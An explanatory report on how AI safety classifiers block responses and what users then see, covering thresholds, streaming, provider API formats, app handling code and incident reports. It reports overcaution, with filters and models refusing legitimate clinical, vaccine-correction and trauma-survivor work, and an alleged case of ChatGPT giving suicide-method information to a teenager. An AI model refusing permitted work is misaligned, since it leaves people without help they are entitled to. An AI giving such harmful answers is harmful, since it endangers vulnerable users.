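# What users see when an AI safety filter blocks a response: blank outputs, refusals and safe fallbacks

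## From the filter's decision to the user's screen

A safety classifier, or safety filter, is a program that scores text for harmful content. It checks what people write to an AI system, what the system writes back, or both. It is separate from the main model, the large language model that writes the answers. Companies add classifiers because language models sometimes produce harmful text despite their training, and a second program can catch some of it. When a score is high enough, the system stops, or blocks, the text.

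The classifier produces scores and a decision, but it doesn't write a reply. What the user sees after a block depends on what the product's developers planned. The same block may lead to an empty screen, an error, a stock sentence or a helpline number.

### How a score becomes a block

Most classifiers are AI models, usually much smaller than the model they monitor. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the classifier that checks for signs of suicide and self-harm on its chat site as "a small AI model that scans the content of active conversations".

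A classifier typically gives a separate score for each kind of harm. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to a free service for developers, describes a classifier that covers thirteen categories, three of them about self-harm. Each score, from 0 to 1, is the classifier's confidence that the content belongs in that category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags only the violence category.

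The line between the two is the threshold. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the rule for a filter that checks answers as

block if P(unsafe | x, y) ≥ η

where x is the user's message, y is the answer so far, P is the classifier's estimate that the answer is unsafe, and η is the threshold. With η at 0.8, an answer that scores 0.86 never reaches the user and one that scores 0.38 does. With η at 0.3 the filter stops both, although not a word of either has changed.

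Some providers sort the scores into levels. In Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the filters on its Gemini models, the levels are negligible, low, medium and high, and developers choose whether to block text rated low and above, medium and above, or only high. These filters block text based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability, even though a reader might find the second more severe. Google's platform for businesses scores both probability and severity and by default uses both to decide what to block, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. On Gemini 2.5 and later models, the adjustable filters are off by default, and Google relies on the model's own training for most uses, with a few fixed protections such as those for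 child safety.

Every threshold produces mistakes, including false positives, which are harmless content that the classifier blocks. One 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum concerns a maths question in which the word "elimination" set off the flags for self-harm and violence. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures filters by their recall, the share of unsafe content they catch, and their specificity, the share of safe content they let through. A filter with 90% specificity has a false-positive rate of 10%. Lowering the threshold raises recall but reduces specificity.

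Filters can wrongly flag a substantial share of safe answers. Yu and colleagues ran several current filters over BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers, and counted a false positive whenever a filter flagged a safe answer at any point as it unfolded. LlamaGuard4-12B wrongly flagged 6.4% of the safe answers, and WildGuard-7B flagged 23.8%. But WildGuard also caught 78% of the unsafe answers by the end of their first sentence, against 47% for LlamaGuard4. The false-positive rate depends as much on the material as on the filter. An older model, LlamaGuard3-8B, had a rate of 9.9% on BeaverTails and 59.4% on a test set that the team built, which includes the main model's reasoning as well as its answers. Developers can therefore learn little from a single advertised error rate about how often a filter will wrongly flag safe answers in a particular product.

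### Checking the prompt, the answer or the stream

Input filtering checks the user's message, or prompt, and output filtering checks the main model's answer. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that does both for the OpenAI models Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud service.

An input filter can block a message that the main model would have answered well, and an output filter can block the good answer itself, since a careful reply about self-harm has to mention self-harm. OpenAI warns developers that a refusal, or any other safety-minded response, can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject.

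Output filtering is simple when the model finishes its answer before anyone sees it. Most chat products, however, stream the answer, showing it token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) as the model writes. If the harmful part comes in the fourth sentence, the user may already have read the first three.

Developers can respond by not streaming the answer. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* explains that the company's toolkit for adding safety checks holds the whole answer by default until every check has finished. The user waits longer but doesn't see any unsafe content that the filter catches. If the developer turns streaming on, the checks run while the text appears, and offending content "may briefly appear". AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a middle course from Amazon's cloud business, whose default mode holds back each chunk of the answer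 until the filter has scanned it. The alternative mode shows chunks immediately, scans them in the background, and blocks the rest of the answer once the filter finds a problem.

Researchers have studied how large the chunks should be. Checking every token means running the filter hundreds of times for a long answer, mostly on fragments too short to judge, while checking once at the end gives the filter the full context but comes too late for a streamed answer. Yu and colleagues propose checking at the end of each sentence. Their system holds a sentence in a buffer and scores it while the main model writes the next one, so the user reads about one sentence behind the model. Across five test sets, it caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe ones. Even with a filter this accurate, some users will see an answer stop after a sentence or two.

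A provider may also delay the stream for selected users. OpenAI says it may do this while it runs extra checks on an answer to someone who may be breaking its rules. The text starts to appear only if the answer passes. OpenAI suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the wait.

### A block and a refusal

People often say "the AI refused" to describe two different events. In a model refusal, the main model writes the refusal itself, as it would any other answer, so it can respond to what the user said, give a reason, and suggest something else. When a classifier blocks a response, a separate program stops the text, and the main model can't explain why. Google's filters, for instance, clear the content of a blocked answer, and Google notes that they give the model no feedback.

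After a block, the user may see no text unless someone has written a message. *Streaming refusals*, an earlier version of Anthropic's developer guide, warned that "No additional refusal message is included," so developers had to supply one. In Anthropic's later *Refusals and fallback*, the sample blocked response still contains no answer, but it includes a one-line explanation that the developer can display. Some blocks match none of the named policy areas and so come without an explanation.

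Anthropic's interface labels a classifier block a "refusal", which is also the everyday word for the model itself declining a request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes the model's own refusals, which arrive as standard text, from blocks, which arrive with a special marker. But a user who reads "I can't help with that" on the screen cannot tell whether the main model wrote the sentence or a developer added it to fill the gap after a block.

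### One message, four stages

Suppose a person opens a wellbeing app and types, "I keep thinking about hurting myself, what do I do?" The company behind the app uses a language model from a provider such as OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. It sends the message to the provider, and the reply comes back through the company to the user.

The first stage is the classifier. Microsoft sorts text about self-harm into four severity levels and blocks medium and above by default. Its example of low severity is someone with thoughts of self-harm asking for advice after a friend's suicide, which is close to the message here. But its description of medium severity includes "fantasies, desire, wishes or personal experiences about self-harm/suicide", and "I keep thinking about hurting myself" could fit that too. The message is near the threshold, so a small change in wording might get it blocked. Other providers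 define their categories differently. OpenAI has one for speakers who are harming themselves or intend to, but this person has described thoughts and no plan. Google has no separate self-harm category among its adjustable filters. The provider builds the classifier and defines its categories, but developers who use Microsoft's or Google's filters can change the threshold. Anthropic sets the safeguards for each of its models itself.

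The classifier's decision then goes through the provider's application programming interface (API), which the app's software and the provider's software use to exchange requests and replies. The app receives either an error code or a reply with a marker and little or no text. Only the provider controls this format. It is meant for the developer's code, and the user should never have to read it.

The third stage is the application, whose code has to detect the marker and respond in whatever way the developer has chosen. Microsoft calls this choice "application specific" and advises developers to decide in advance how to handle blocked prompts. OpenAI's moderation service leaves even more to the developer. OpenAI describes its scores as signals for the developer's own policy, so a high self-harm score could lead to a block, a review by a person, or no action. If the developer never planned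 for a block, the code may pass on an empty reply.

Finally, the screen shows whatever the application sends it, in a design that the developer also controls. The user can do little beyond rewording the message, sending it again or leaving. For blocked questions about biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* recommends narrowing the request, pressing the thumbs-down button and, if the problem persists, writing to support with the time, the model and the request ID. A researcher with a blocked laboratory question can follow these steps, but they are a lot to ask of someone who has just written about hurting themselves.

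In products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai, one company runs all four stages, which makes it easier to match what the user sees to the reason for the flag. On Claude.ai, when Anthropic's self-harm classifier flags a conversation, a banner appears that points the user to helplines and trained professionals. A flag therefore does not have to block the response.

### What the user may get

For the person in the wellbeing app, a block can end in any of six ways.

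| Outcome | What appears on the screen | Where the words come from |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | Nothing, a cut-off text or a technical failure, with no sign that a safety filter acted | Nowhere, or a standard error text |
| Generic refusal | A short stock sentence such as "I can't help with that", the same for every topic | The developer or provider, in advance |
| Templated safe completion | A prewritten message for the topic, here self-harm, that offers help or a next step | The developer or provider, in advance |
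| Generated safe completion | An answer to this particular message that gives what help it can and leaves out the harmful part | The model, at that moment |
| Fallback model | An answer from a second model, which receives the request after the block | The second model |
| Handover to a person | A reply from a human being, such as a counsellor, or a notice that one will follow | That person |

A model can generate a safe completion even when no classifier has stepped in, as OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do. In the company's example, a user asks for instructions on lighting fireworks, and the model explains why it cannot fully comply and gives only general guidance to check the appropriate manuals. After a block, the application has to ask a model for such an answer, which may also have to pass the output filter.

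### When the filter trips and when it breaks

In the cases so far, the filter has tripped, meaning that it scored a text above its threshold. It worked as its makers intended, even where its verdict was wrong. A filter can also break down and produce no score because it crashes, loses its connection or takes too long. On 1 and 2 November 2025, customers of OpenAI's moderation service may have seen more errors than usual for about 36 hours, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025). Their users' messages did not cause these errors.

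Providers respond differently when the filter itself fails. If the Azure filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered, which engineers call fail-open. The user sees an ordinary answer, and the only trace is an error note in the data, which the developer has to look for. Google lets customers of one business product choose between fail-open and rejecting the request, or fail-closed, and Google's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API* lists fail-closed as the default. OpenAI returns an error instead of the scores and leaves the next step to the developer's code.

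In a fail-closed system, users can see the same blank screen whether the filter has broken down or blocked a response. If it has broken down, the same message may go through an hour later, but Anthropic warns that resending a blocked request to the same model usually brings another refusal. If an app shows "Something went wrong, please try again" in both cases, someone whose request for help with thoughts of self-harm was blocked will probably retry and be blocked again.

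## How a block becomes a blank, an error or a cut-off sentence

After a block, the provider still has to send the app a reply over HTTP, the protocol behind the web. Each reply starts with a status number, such as 200 for a successful request or 400 for one the server rejected. The labelled fields after it normally include one that holds the model's text. Some providers report a block as an error, others report it as a successful request with no text, and a few do both.

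### Errors and empty successes

On Azure, the format depends on whether the filter blocked the prompt or the answer. Microsoft rejects a blocked prompt with a 400 error and the code "content_filter". A blocked answer arrives with status 200, but the finish_reason field, which records why the model stopped writing, contains "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop". The text is normally missing, though part of a long answer occasionally gets through. This format is useful when developers request several answers to the same prompt, because the others still arrive if the filter stops one, whereas an error would discard them all.

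Google's *Process blocked responses* explains that the main Gemini format leaves out different parts of the reply depending on whether Google blocked the prompt or the answer. After a blocked prompt, the reply has no "candidates", the list that normally holds the answers, and a separate field gives a blockReason. After a blocked answer, the list contains a candidate with a finishReason, such as "SAFETY", but no content. Code that always looks for the reason inside the first candidate may therefore crash when Google blocks the prompt. The newer Interactions API returns a 400 error in both cases, so a developer who switches to it has to rewrite this part of the app.

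Anthropic returns every classifier block as a successful response, with status 200, an empty list where the text should be, and the stop_reason "refusal". Two more fields hold a category and a one-line explanation for the user. The five categories are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, requests for the model's internal reasoning, and other harms. Anthropic advises developers to display the explanation but not to write code that depends on its wording, which may change.

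OpenAI's two main formats report a block differently. *Chat*, OpenAI's reference for the Chat Completions format, lists the same finish_reason as Azure, "content_filter". The Responses format marks the response as incomplete and gives "content_filter" as the reason. Both formats have a separate place for a refusal that the model wrote itself, so the app can tell it from a block.

Some of OpenAI's checks produce errors instead. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error with the code "cyber_policy". Another check uses anonymous identifiers that developers can attach to each of their users. After what it considers a high-confidence violation, OpenAI answers every later GPT-5 request under that user's identifier with an "identifier blocked" error, so the user could ask for a recipe and get an error because of something they wrote weeks before.

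Apple's model runs on the user's phone or computer, so a block returns no HTTP status. In *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a talk for app developers, Kery and Chu (2025) explain that Apple's filters, called guardrails, check both input and output and raise an error in the app's code. The input includes the developer's instructions, so a block may have nothing to do with what the user wrote. A model refusal raises a different error. In the forum thread *Foundation Models*, the developer of a health app used this difference to work out that the model, rather than the guardrails, had refused to summarize glucose and menstrual data.

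### What the app has to check

The simplest possible app sends the message and displays the text:

```
reply = ask_model(message)
show(reply.text)
```

These two lines work for every ordinary answer, so a developer who tests only ordinary questions won't notice anything wrong. But if the filter blocks the answer, the text field is empty and the app displays an empty speech bubble. If the provider returns an error for a blocked prompt, the first line fails and the user sees whatever the app displays when it crashes.

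Google notes in its sample code for Gemini that a blocked answer prints as "None". The sample sets the filters to their strictest and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter blocks the answer as harassment, with a probability score of 0.72. In an early case from a real app, described in the OpenAI forum thread *Prompt through GPT3.5 Turbo returns "undefined"*, the app returned "undefined" instead of an answer until its developer checked the finish reason and found "content_filter".

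A safer version checks the reason before it displays anything:

```
try:
    reply = ask_model(message)
except error:
    if error is a safety block:
        show(safety_message(error.category))
    else:
        show("We couldn't connect. Please try again.")
    stop

if reply.reason is a safety block:
    show(safety_message(reply.category))
else if reply.text is empty:
    save_for_developer(reply)
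    show("No answer came through. Please try again.")
else:
    show(reply.text)
```

The developer writes the safety_message function in advance. It takes the category, if there is one, and returns a suitable message. If someone types "I keep thinking about hurting myself" and the filter blocks the answer, the first version shows them nothing, while the second shows a message that a person wrote for such cases.

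This only works well if the category is specific enough. Azure's filter has a self-harm category, so the code can pick a message with a helpline number. On Claude, a block of the same conversation would presumably fall under "other harms" or come with no category. Gemini's adjustable filters have no self-harm category either, and OpenAI's reason field contains only "content_filter". OpenAI does let developers request moderation scores that cover self-harm along with the answer. On most of these services, developers who want to offer the right help after a block have to run their own check on what the user wrote.

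The branch for empty text is necessary because filters aren't the only cause of blanks. *Responses API*, a developer's February 2026 report on OpenAI's forum, describes how some models use up their whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and stop before writing anything to the user. The text is empty, but the reason field contains "max_output_tokens". A safety message would be wrong here, and a larger allowance would probably fix the problem.

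Developers can also miss blocks in their own statistics. Many teams track the share of requests that end in errors, but Claude's refusals don't count as errors. Anthropic warns that this monitoring won't detect them and advises developers to count them separately. Otherwise, an app could show blanks to hundreds of people while the developer's dashboard looks normal. When developers submit many requests as a batch, Anthropic lists the refused ones as "succeeded". In its service for agents, which carry out longer tasks, a refused turn can even have the stop reason "end_turn", so the code has to check a second field as well.

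Kery and Chu say that when guardrails block something the user didn't request, such as an automatic suggestion, the app can ignore the error without telling the user. But if someone is waiting for a response, the app should explain that it can't process the request, and it can offer something else to do. In Image Playground, Apple's image generator, for example, people can undo the prompt that caused the error.

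### When the reason gets lost

An app often reaches the provider through other software, and each extra layer can drop the reason for a block. Thinkwise sells a platform for building business applications, with a ready-made step for calling a language model. When Azure blocks a prompt, the step returns only "-1 (unknown)". *Pass on content filter (400) error in LLM process action response* (2025) is a still-open request on the Thinkwise forum for a separate return code, so that applications can show users a friendlier message. Until Thinkwise adds one, developers on the platform can't use the second version of the code above, because the reason is lost before the reply reaches the application.

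The same can happen inside a single company's software. In the Apple developer forum thread *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, the error appeared only as a number, and an Apple engineer explained that it meant a guardrail violation. A user who reads "error 2" has no reason to connect it with anything they wrote.

A reply may also contain text that looks like an answer. LaBossiere (2026) reported in *Content filters hitting with no explanation despite being set to annotate only* that GPT-5.2 on Azure had blocked questions such as what a particular company does. The reply contained a stock apology and the reason "content_filter", but the details field was empty. A volunteer moderator suggested that a second, fixed filter had acted underneath the adjustable one. The two-line app would display the apology, and the user and developer would probably think the model had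 refused.

Reason codes can also be wrong. In *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors*, a developer asked Apple's model to find the time in "Go to gym at 7PM". The error message began with a warning that the prompt might contain "sensitive or unsafe content", but further down it listed a missing file that the safety system needed. The filter had apparently failed, so an app that relied on the first line would wrongly tell users that their prompt was unsafe.

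The hardest cases are replies with no text and no sign of a problem. In the thread *Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview*, a developer processing changes to open-source code received empty answers with the finishReason "STOP", which marks a normal ending. The usage figures showed that the model had consumed tokens, and the developer had turned off blocking in every adjustable category. Another user got empty replies when extracting text from thousands of images, and a third user reported them in 20 to 30% of runs on a different Gemini model.

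Users variously blamed a hidden check that removes the finished answer, low confidence in reading poor images, and a setting for how long the model reasons. One user ran the same code through a new account and got no empty responses in 1,000 frames, while the old account produced hundreds. If the images were the same too, a filter that checks only content should have treated both accounts alike. The cause remains unknown. The safest course for the app is to treat an empty response marked "STOP" as a fault, tell the user that no answer arrived, and save the response for investigation.

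### Text that stops or disappears

When an app streams its answers, the user can see a block happen. Azure, like AWS, can check the text before or after it appears, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. By default, Azure checks first, so a block ends the answer after the last approved chunk, perhaps mid-sentence.

In the other mode, called asynchronous filtering, Microsoft guarantees that the signal to stop arrives within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 words) of the offending text, so the user may have read a whole paragraph by then. In Microsoft's example, someone asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and sees the first words arrive one by one before the copyright filter ends the stream.

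Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. When Microsoft described asynchronous filtering in November 2023, it required customers to apply for approval because some harmful text might get through. Any customer can now switch the mode on.

Once a block has interrupted an answer, the app can leave the partial text on the screen or remove it. Microsoft tells developers who use asynchronous filtering to provide a way to remove text that the user has already seen. Anthropic likewise advises developers to discard the partial output of a refused answer. Besides removing any harmful passage, this can protect users from incomplete information. For example, if an answer about a painkiller stops after the adult dose but before the daily maximum, the fragment could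 be more dangerous than either the full answer or none.

Removing an answer after it has appeared also causes problems. In *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, a thread about Google's site for trying out its models, users complained that full answers vanished after appearing. A Google employee replied about the error messages but did not explain the erased answers. Users who see this happen know that an answer existed, and may suspect a bug or a deliberate decision to hide it. The app can avoid some of this confusion by putting a short explanation where the text was.

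An answer can also stop mid-sentence because it has reached its length limit, which looks the same on screen as a filter cutting it off. In Gemini's replies, the code is "MAX_TOKENS" for the length limit and "SAFETY" for the adjustable filters. An app that reads the code can offer a "continue" button when the answer was too long and an explanation when a filter stopped it. Without that check, the app may offer "continue" after a block.

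For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the "cyber_policy" error may arrive while a streamed answer is still appearing. OpenAI also delays some streams to run extra checks, and if the answer fails them, the stream never begins. The app's code then has to stop any loading spinner, or the user could keep waiting for an answer that isn't coming.

### A refused message in the history

A block can also affect later messages. A language model doesn't store the conversation between requests, so the app usually resends the whole history with each new message. If a refused message stays in that history, the classifier presumably checks it again along with the user's new message.

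In the wellbeing app, the person might drop the subject after a block and write, "Never mind. Can you help me get to sleep?" That request is harmless on its own, but the app sends it along with the earlier messages about self-harm, so the person gets a second refusal, this time apparently for asking about sleep.

Anthropic tells developers that they must reset the conversation after a streaming refusal or they will get more refusals. They can remove or reword the message that caused the block, or clear the whole history. Anthropic's sample code clears everything. This is simple and reliable, but the model loses everything the user has told it, including facts that matter for safety, such as a health condition or a medicine. The old messages may still be on the screen, with nothing to show that the model can no longer read them. Removing only the refused message and any partial answer keeps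 more of the conversation. An app that clears everything should at least tell the user that the conversation is starting again.

### How much a block should reveal

Providers give developers very different amounts of information about a block.

| Provider | What the reply can reveal |
|---|---|
| Microsoft (Azure) | The category that triggered the filter and its severity, though the details are sometimes missing |
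| Google (Gemini) | For the adjustable filters, a probability and a severity score in each category; for other blocks, a short code, which may be just "OTHER" |
| Anthropic (Claude) | One of five categories and a one-line explanation, or neither |
| OpenAI | "content_filter", or for some cybersecurity requests "cyber_policy" |
| Apple (on-device model) | A guardrail violation and a general phrase about sensitive content |

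Detailed error messages help honest developers find a filter's mistakes. *Azure OpenAI API HTTP 400 content filter error* describes a block on a company's purchasing system, which had sent a request about a detection tube, a standard product for monitoring gas in workplaces. The error listed every category as safe or undetected except one, which the filter had rated medium, so the developer could see which category had caused the mistaken block. LaBossiere had to guess the cause because the details field was empty.

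A category is less useful when the app has handled a lot of text. *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool* describes a developer's research assistant that searches and reads files over many steps. The assistant stopped with the reason "content filter", although the developer could find nothing in the files that should have triggered it. To fix the problem, the developer would need to know which passage triggered the filter as well as the category.

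Users benefit from an explanation too. When someone reports a mistaken block, OpenAI asks for the exact safety message they received, which they can't provide if the app showed a blank. OpenAI also tells users that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation of its rules. An app can include the same reassurance in its own message. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, on Apple's forum, a developer's journal entry about a violent crime against a friend had triggered the guardrails. The developer asked for more specific errors, "so we are not guessing how we are crossing the guardrail".

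The argument against disclosure is that the same details help people probing the filter learn, over many attempts, where its limits are. Numerical scores reveal more than categories because they show how close a text came to the threshold. Hiding the reason slows these people down but doesn't stop them, since they can still see which requests get through.

A category label probably helps an honest user more than an attacker. Someone who asks for malware already knows the request concerns cybersecurity, but the label may be the only clue to why the system refused a question about a gas detector. The case for showing scores is much weaker, because few people could use a harassment probability of 0.72.

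The app also doesn't have to pass on everything it receives. Its code can use the category to choose a message and keep the scores in a log for the developer. The person in the wellbeing app would then see an offer of support, without the words "self-harm, severity: medium". But this hides the filter's details only from the app's users. Anyone who opens a developer account with the provider, even to probe the filter, gets the full reply.

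Providers therefore also try to make repeated attempts expensive or risky. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before the model writes anything, and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. The charge applies to biological harm, competing AI models and requests for internal reasoning, the categories in which Anthropic measured few false positives as of September 2026. It does not apply to cyber or other harms. Honest users should therefore seldom pay for a mistaken block, and Anthropic can still name the category in its reply.

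If OpenAI finds enough suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may suspend access for a whole organisation. If the organisation attaches an identifier to each user, OpenAI may suspend only the user involved, after warnings and a human review. Anyone who thinks the suspension is a mistake can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends. The "identifier blocked" error is harsher because OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an individual identifier. If OpenAI blocks someone by mistake, a clear on-screen message can explain the error but can't restore their access.

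## What incident reports show

Public reports about safety filters describe two opposite failures. In one, a filter blocks legitimate work, such as a psychiatrist's notes, and a developer complains on a support forum. In the other, a company's system flags a dangerous conversation but no effective action follows, and the people harmed or their families sue. Several of these lawsuits concern suicides and killings.

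### Survivors' accounts on Gemini

Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, used Google's Gemini to build apps that help survivors of sexual violence record what happened to them and turn it into a structured report for legal use. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, Darcy told The Register, a technology news site, that this version would not process accounts of sexual violence, although he had set the filters to allow them. He said therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used the apps, and that some got stuck in the middle of intake interviews with clients.

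Darcy also described InnerPiece, another developer's app for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse. Its users now see a message saying that their experiences were too explicit to process. This is particularly bad for someone who has just described an assault, because it implies that they did something wrong by describing it.

The team behind the reporting tool described the effect on users in a post on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*. It said survivors who had previously received detailed, structured reports now got refusals like "I can't help with that", or what the team called "hollow boilerplate that's worse than nothing". The team had its own filter, which users could switch off, and had been negotiating a contract with Google worth five figures a month.

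A filter may not have caused this. The team had turned off every adjustable filter, and Gemini's filters leave a blocked answer empty. The stock phrases were therefore probably refusals by the main model, which no filter setting could have prevented. The team also wrote that the model sometimes "shuts down", which could mean that one of Google's fixed protections blocked the response. The developers apparently couldn't tell which had happened.

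Some developers had not chosen the new version. One forum user explained that Google had redirected requests for the dated March version to the May one without warning, so an app's behaviour could change overnight even if its code stayed the same. Another replied that the May version was a preview meant for testing and feedback, not for finished products. That is a fair criticism of anyone who builds a service for traumatised people on a preview, but developers who request a model by its date reasonably expect to get that model.

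Google confirmed that it knew about the problem but had not explained it when Techzine published its article. On the forum, the title of a related thread, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, was changed to include the words "Still silence from Google".

### Clinical notes, vaccine questions and accident records

The Azure cases are easier to interpret because the developers could see that a filter had acted. In *Azure OpenAI*, a November post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described a transcription product that already worked well for doctors. When his company extended it to psychologists and psychiatrists, the self-harm filter blocked phrases such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied", "no self-injury intentions" and "patient reports past suicidal ideation".

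In a medical record, "denied" means the clinician asked and the patient said no, so the filter was blocking the finding that a patient was not suicidal. Clinicians have to record these findings, so they couldn't solve the problem by leaving the phrases out.

A moderator from Microsoft's support staff agreed that the phrases were "medically necessary, non-harmful statements" and that the system could wrongly treat them as unsafe. The moderator said the filter is deliberately conservative about self-harm and can't inherently tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. Microsoft can grant narrow exceptions to clinical customers who document safeguards such as verified logins, audit records and patient consent. Müller had already asked for one, and support staff told him they had forwarded his request, but he saw no change. He warned that his company might have to switch providers.

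Müller doesn't describe what the clinicians saw on their screens, but at one point he writes that the filter "blocks or redacts" the phrases. An empty note is a nuisance that the clinician will notice. Müller reports no case of a note that looks complete but lacks the line about suicide, but such a note could do more harm, because a colleague who reads it a month later can't tell whether the patient denied suicidal thoughts or nobody asked.

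*Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, May 2026) describes a voicebot that answers the public's questions about vaccination from official public-health material. The bot could answer "Are vaccines safe?" and "Do they contain poisons?", but Azure blocked "I heard they cause autism. Is this true?" before the model could write anything. Azure also blocked "So this vaccine doesn't cause autism?", from a caller who seems to have reached the right conclusion and wants to confirm it.

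Callers who had heard the rumour therefore got no correction. Rota reports that the block unexpectedly triggered the app's fallback routine, but does not report what the caller heard. A voice line has no screen to show an explanation, and a caller who gets an evasive reply about the rumour may well take it as a sign that the rumour is true.

Rota reproduced the problem in several healthcare bots. A Microsoft moderator replied that false positives "can happen occasionally". That may be accurate for Azure as a whole, but it doesn't help this developer. If questions about vaccines and autism made up one in 10,000 harmless requests and the filter blocked all of them, they would add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate, but the voicebot would fail every time a caller raised the subject.

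Neither Rota nor the people who replied identified the category that caused the block. A volunteer moderator suggested that the filter treats certain phrasings as dangerous medical misinformation, whatever the speaker's intention. This is consistent with which questions were blocked and which were answered, but it is an outsider's guess.

A similar problem affected legal and insurance work. In February 2026, *Azure AI Foundry Agent* (JDA, 2026) described an assistant at a forensic engineering firm, which investigates the causes of accidents. Staff used it in Microsoft Teams to search the firm's own case files. When they looked for forklift accidents, they typed nothing violent, but descriptions of injuries in the files triggered the violence filter, and the search ended with the message "ErrorBodyStreamBuffer was aborted".

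Microsoft's moderator called this "expected behavior". The filter still blocks some violent content at its most permissive ordinary setting, and only customers with special approval can loosen it further. Microsoft had no public application form for that approval, so the firm would have to request it through its account team or official support.

In all three Azure cases, the filter reacted to the subject the product was built to handle. Rewording one request might get it through, but the next patient's notes or accident report would cover the same subject.

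### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework and, according to his parents' legal complaint, came to treat it as a "confidant and therapist" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son and gave him information about suicide methods.

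Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages in the case as self-harm content. The family alleges that 181 of these scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. A threshold of 0.9 would have caught only those 23. According to the family, the system flagged two or three messages a week in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. That rise was a clearer sign than most of the individual scores, but a filter that scores each message separately can't detect it unless another part of the system adds up the flags.

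The family also says that the classifier had flagged hundreds of messages but scored the last photograph Adam uploaded at 0% for self-harm. He uploaded it on the day he died, and the family says it showed that he was in immediate danger.

The family presents the scores as ones OpenAI's systems recorded during the conversations, but they may have been produced later. For the photograph, the family cites OpenAI's moderation service for developers, which anyone with the saved chats could have used afterward. If the family's lawyers did this, the scores show what OpenAI's technology could detect, but not what OpenAI knew at the time.

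The family also alleges that OpenAI never stopped any of the conversations, although it had the technology to do so and used it to block requests for copyrighted material. Adam kept receiving answers. According to Fortune, some included crisis resources, but many did not.

OpenAI's lawyers responded in court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times" (Insurance Journal, 2025), and that his chat history showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death. They said he had told the chatbot about years of suicidal thoughts that began before he used it, and about people who had ignored his cries for help. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use by using ChatGPT as OpenAI had designed it.

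The two counts are consistent, since a system can flag 377 messages, recommend help more than 100 times and still give harmful answers in between. Dividing one count by the other wouldn't show how often a flag led to a recommendation, because some recommendations may have come in reply to unflagged messages, and one reply may have contained several. It would be more useful to know what ChatGPT wrote directly after each flagged message, but that requires the full transcripts.

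In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them. In December 2025, it added that the family wanted only a selected portion to stay sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

The parents want OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss suicide or self-harm methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). They also say OpenAI could have redirected Adam to safety resources or flagged his messages for human review. Users would experience these measures very differently. Ending the conversation would prevent more harmful answers, but if the app did nothing else, it would leave a suicidal teenager with a chat that no longer responds.

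After the parents sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT and receive alerts if it detects possible distress. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could be notified when the user may need support. With these changes, a flag can alert another person as well as change the words on the user's screen.

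### When a flag closes the account

In other cases OpenAI did act on a flag by closing the user's account. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes the best-known case. According to one of the lawsuits, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. The user opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. Authorities say that in February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

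OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting. Altman apologised to the community for not alerting the police when OpenAI flagged the first account.

Seven families sued in April 2026, and people who were present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat and recommended contacting the police, but that the public relations team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies this. He says that neither public relations nor Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs name, had any part in the decision.

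The two sides disagree about the decision but agree on the order of events. The automated system detected the danger, and OpenAI used the strongest measure it has inside its own product. That measure failed because a person can open another account in minutes.

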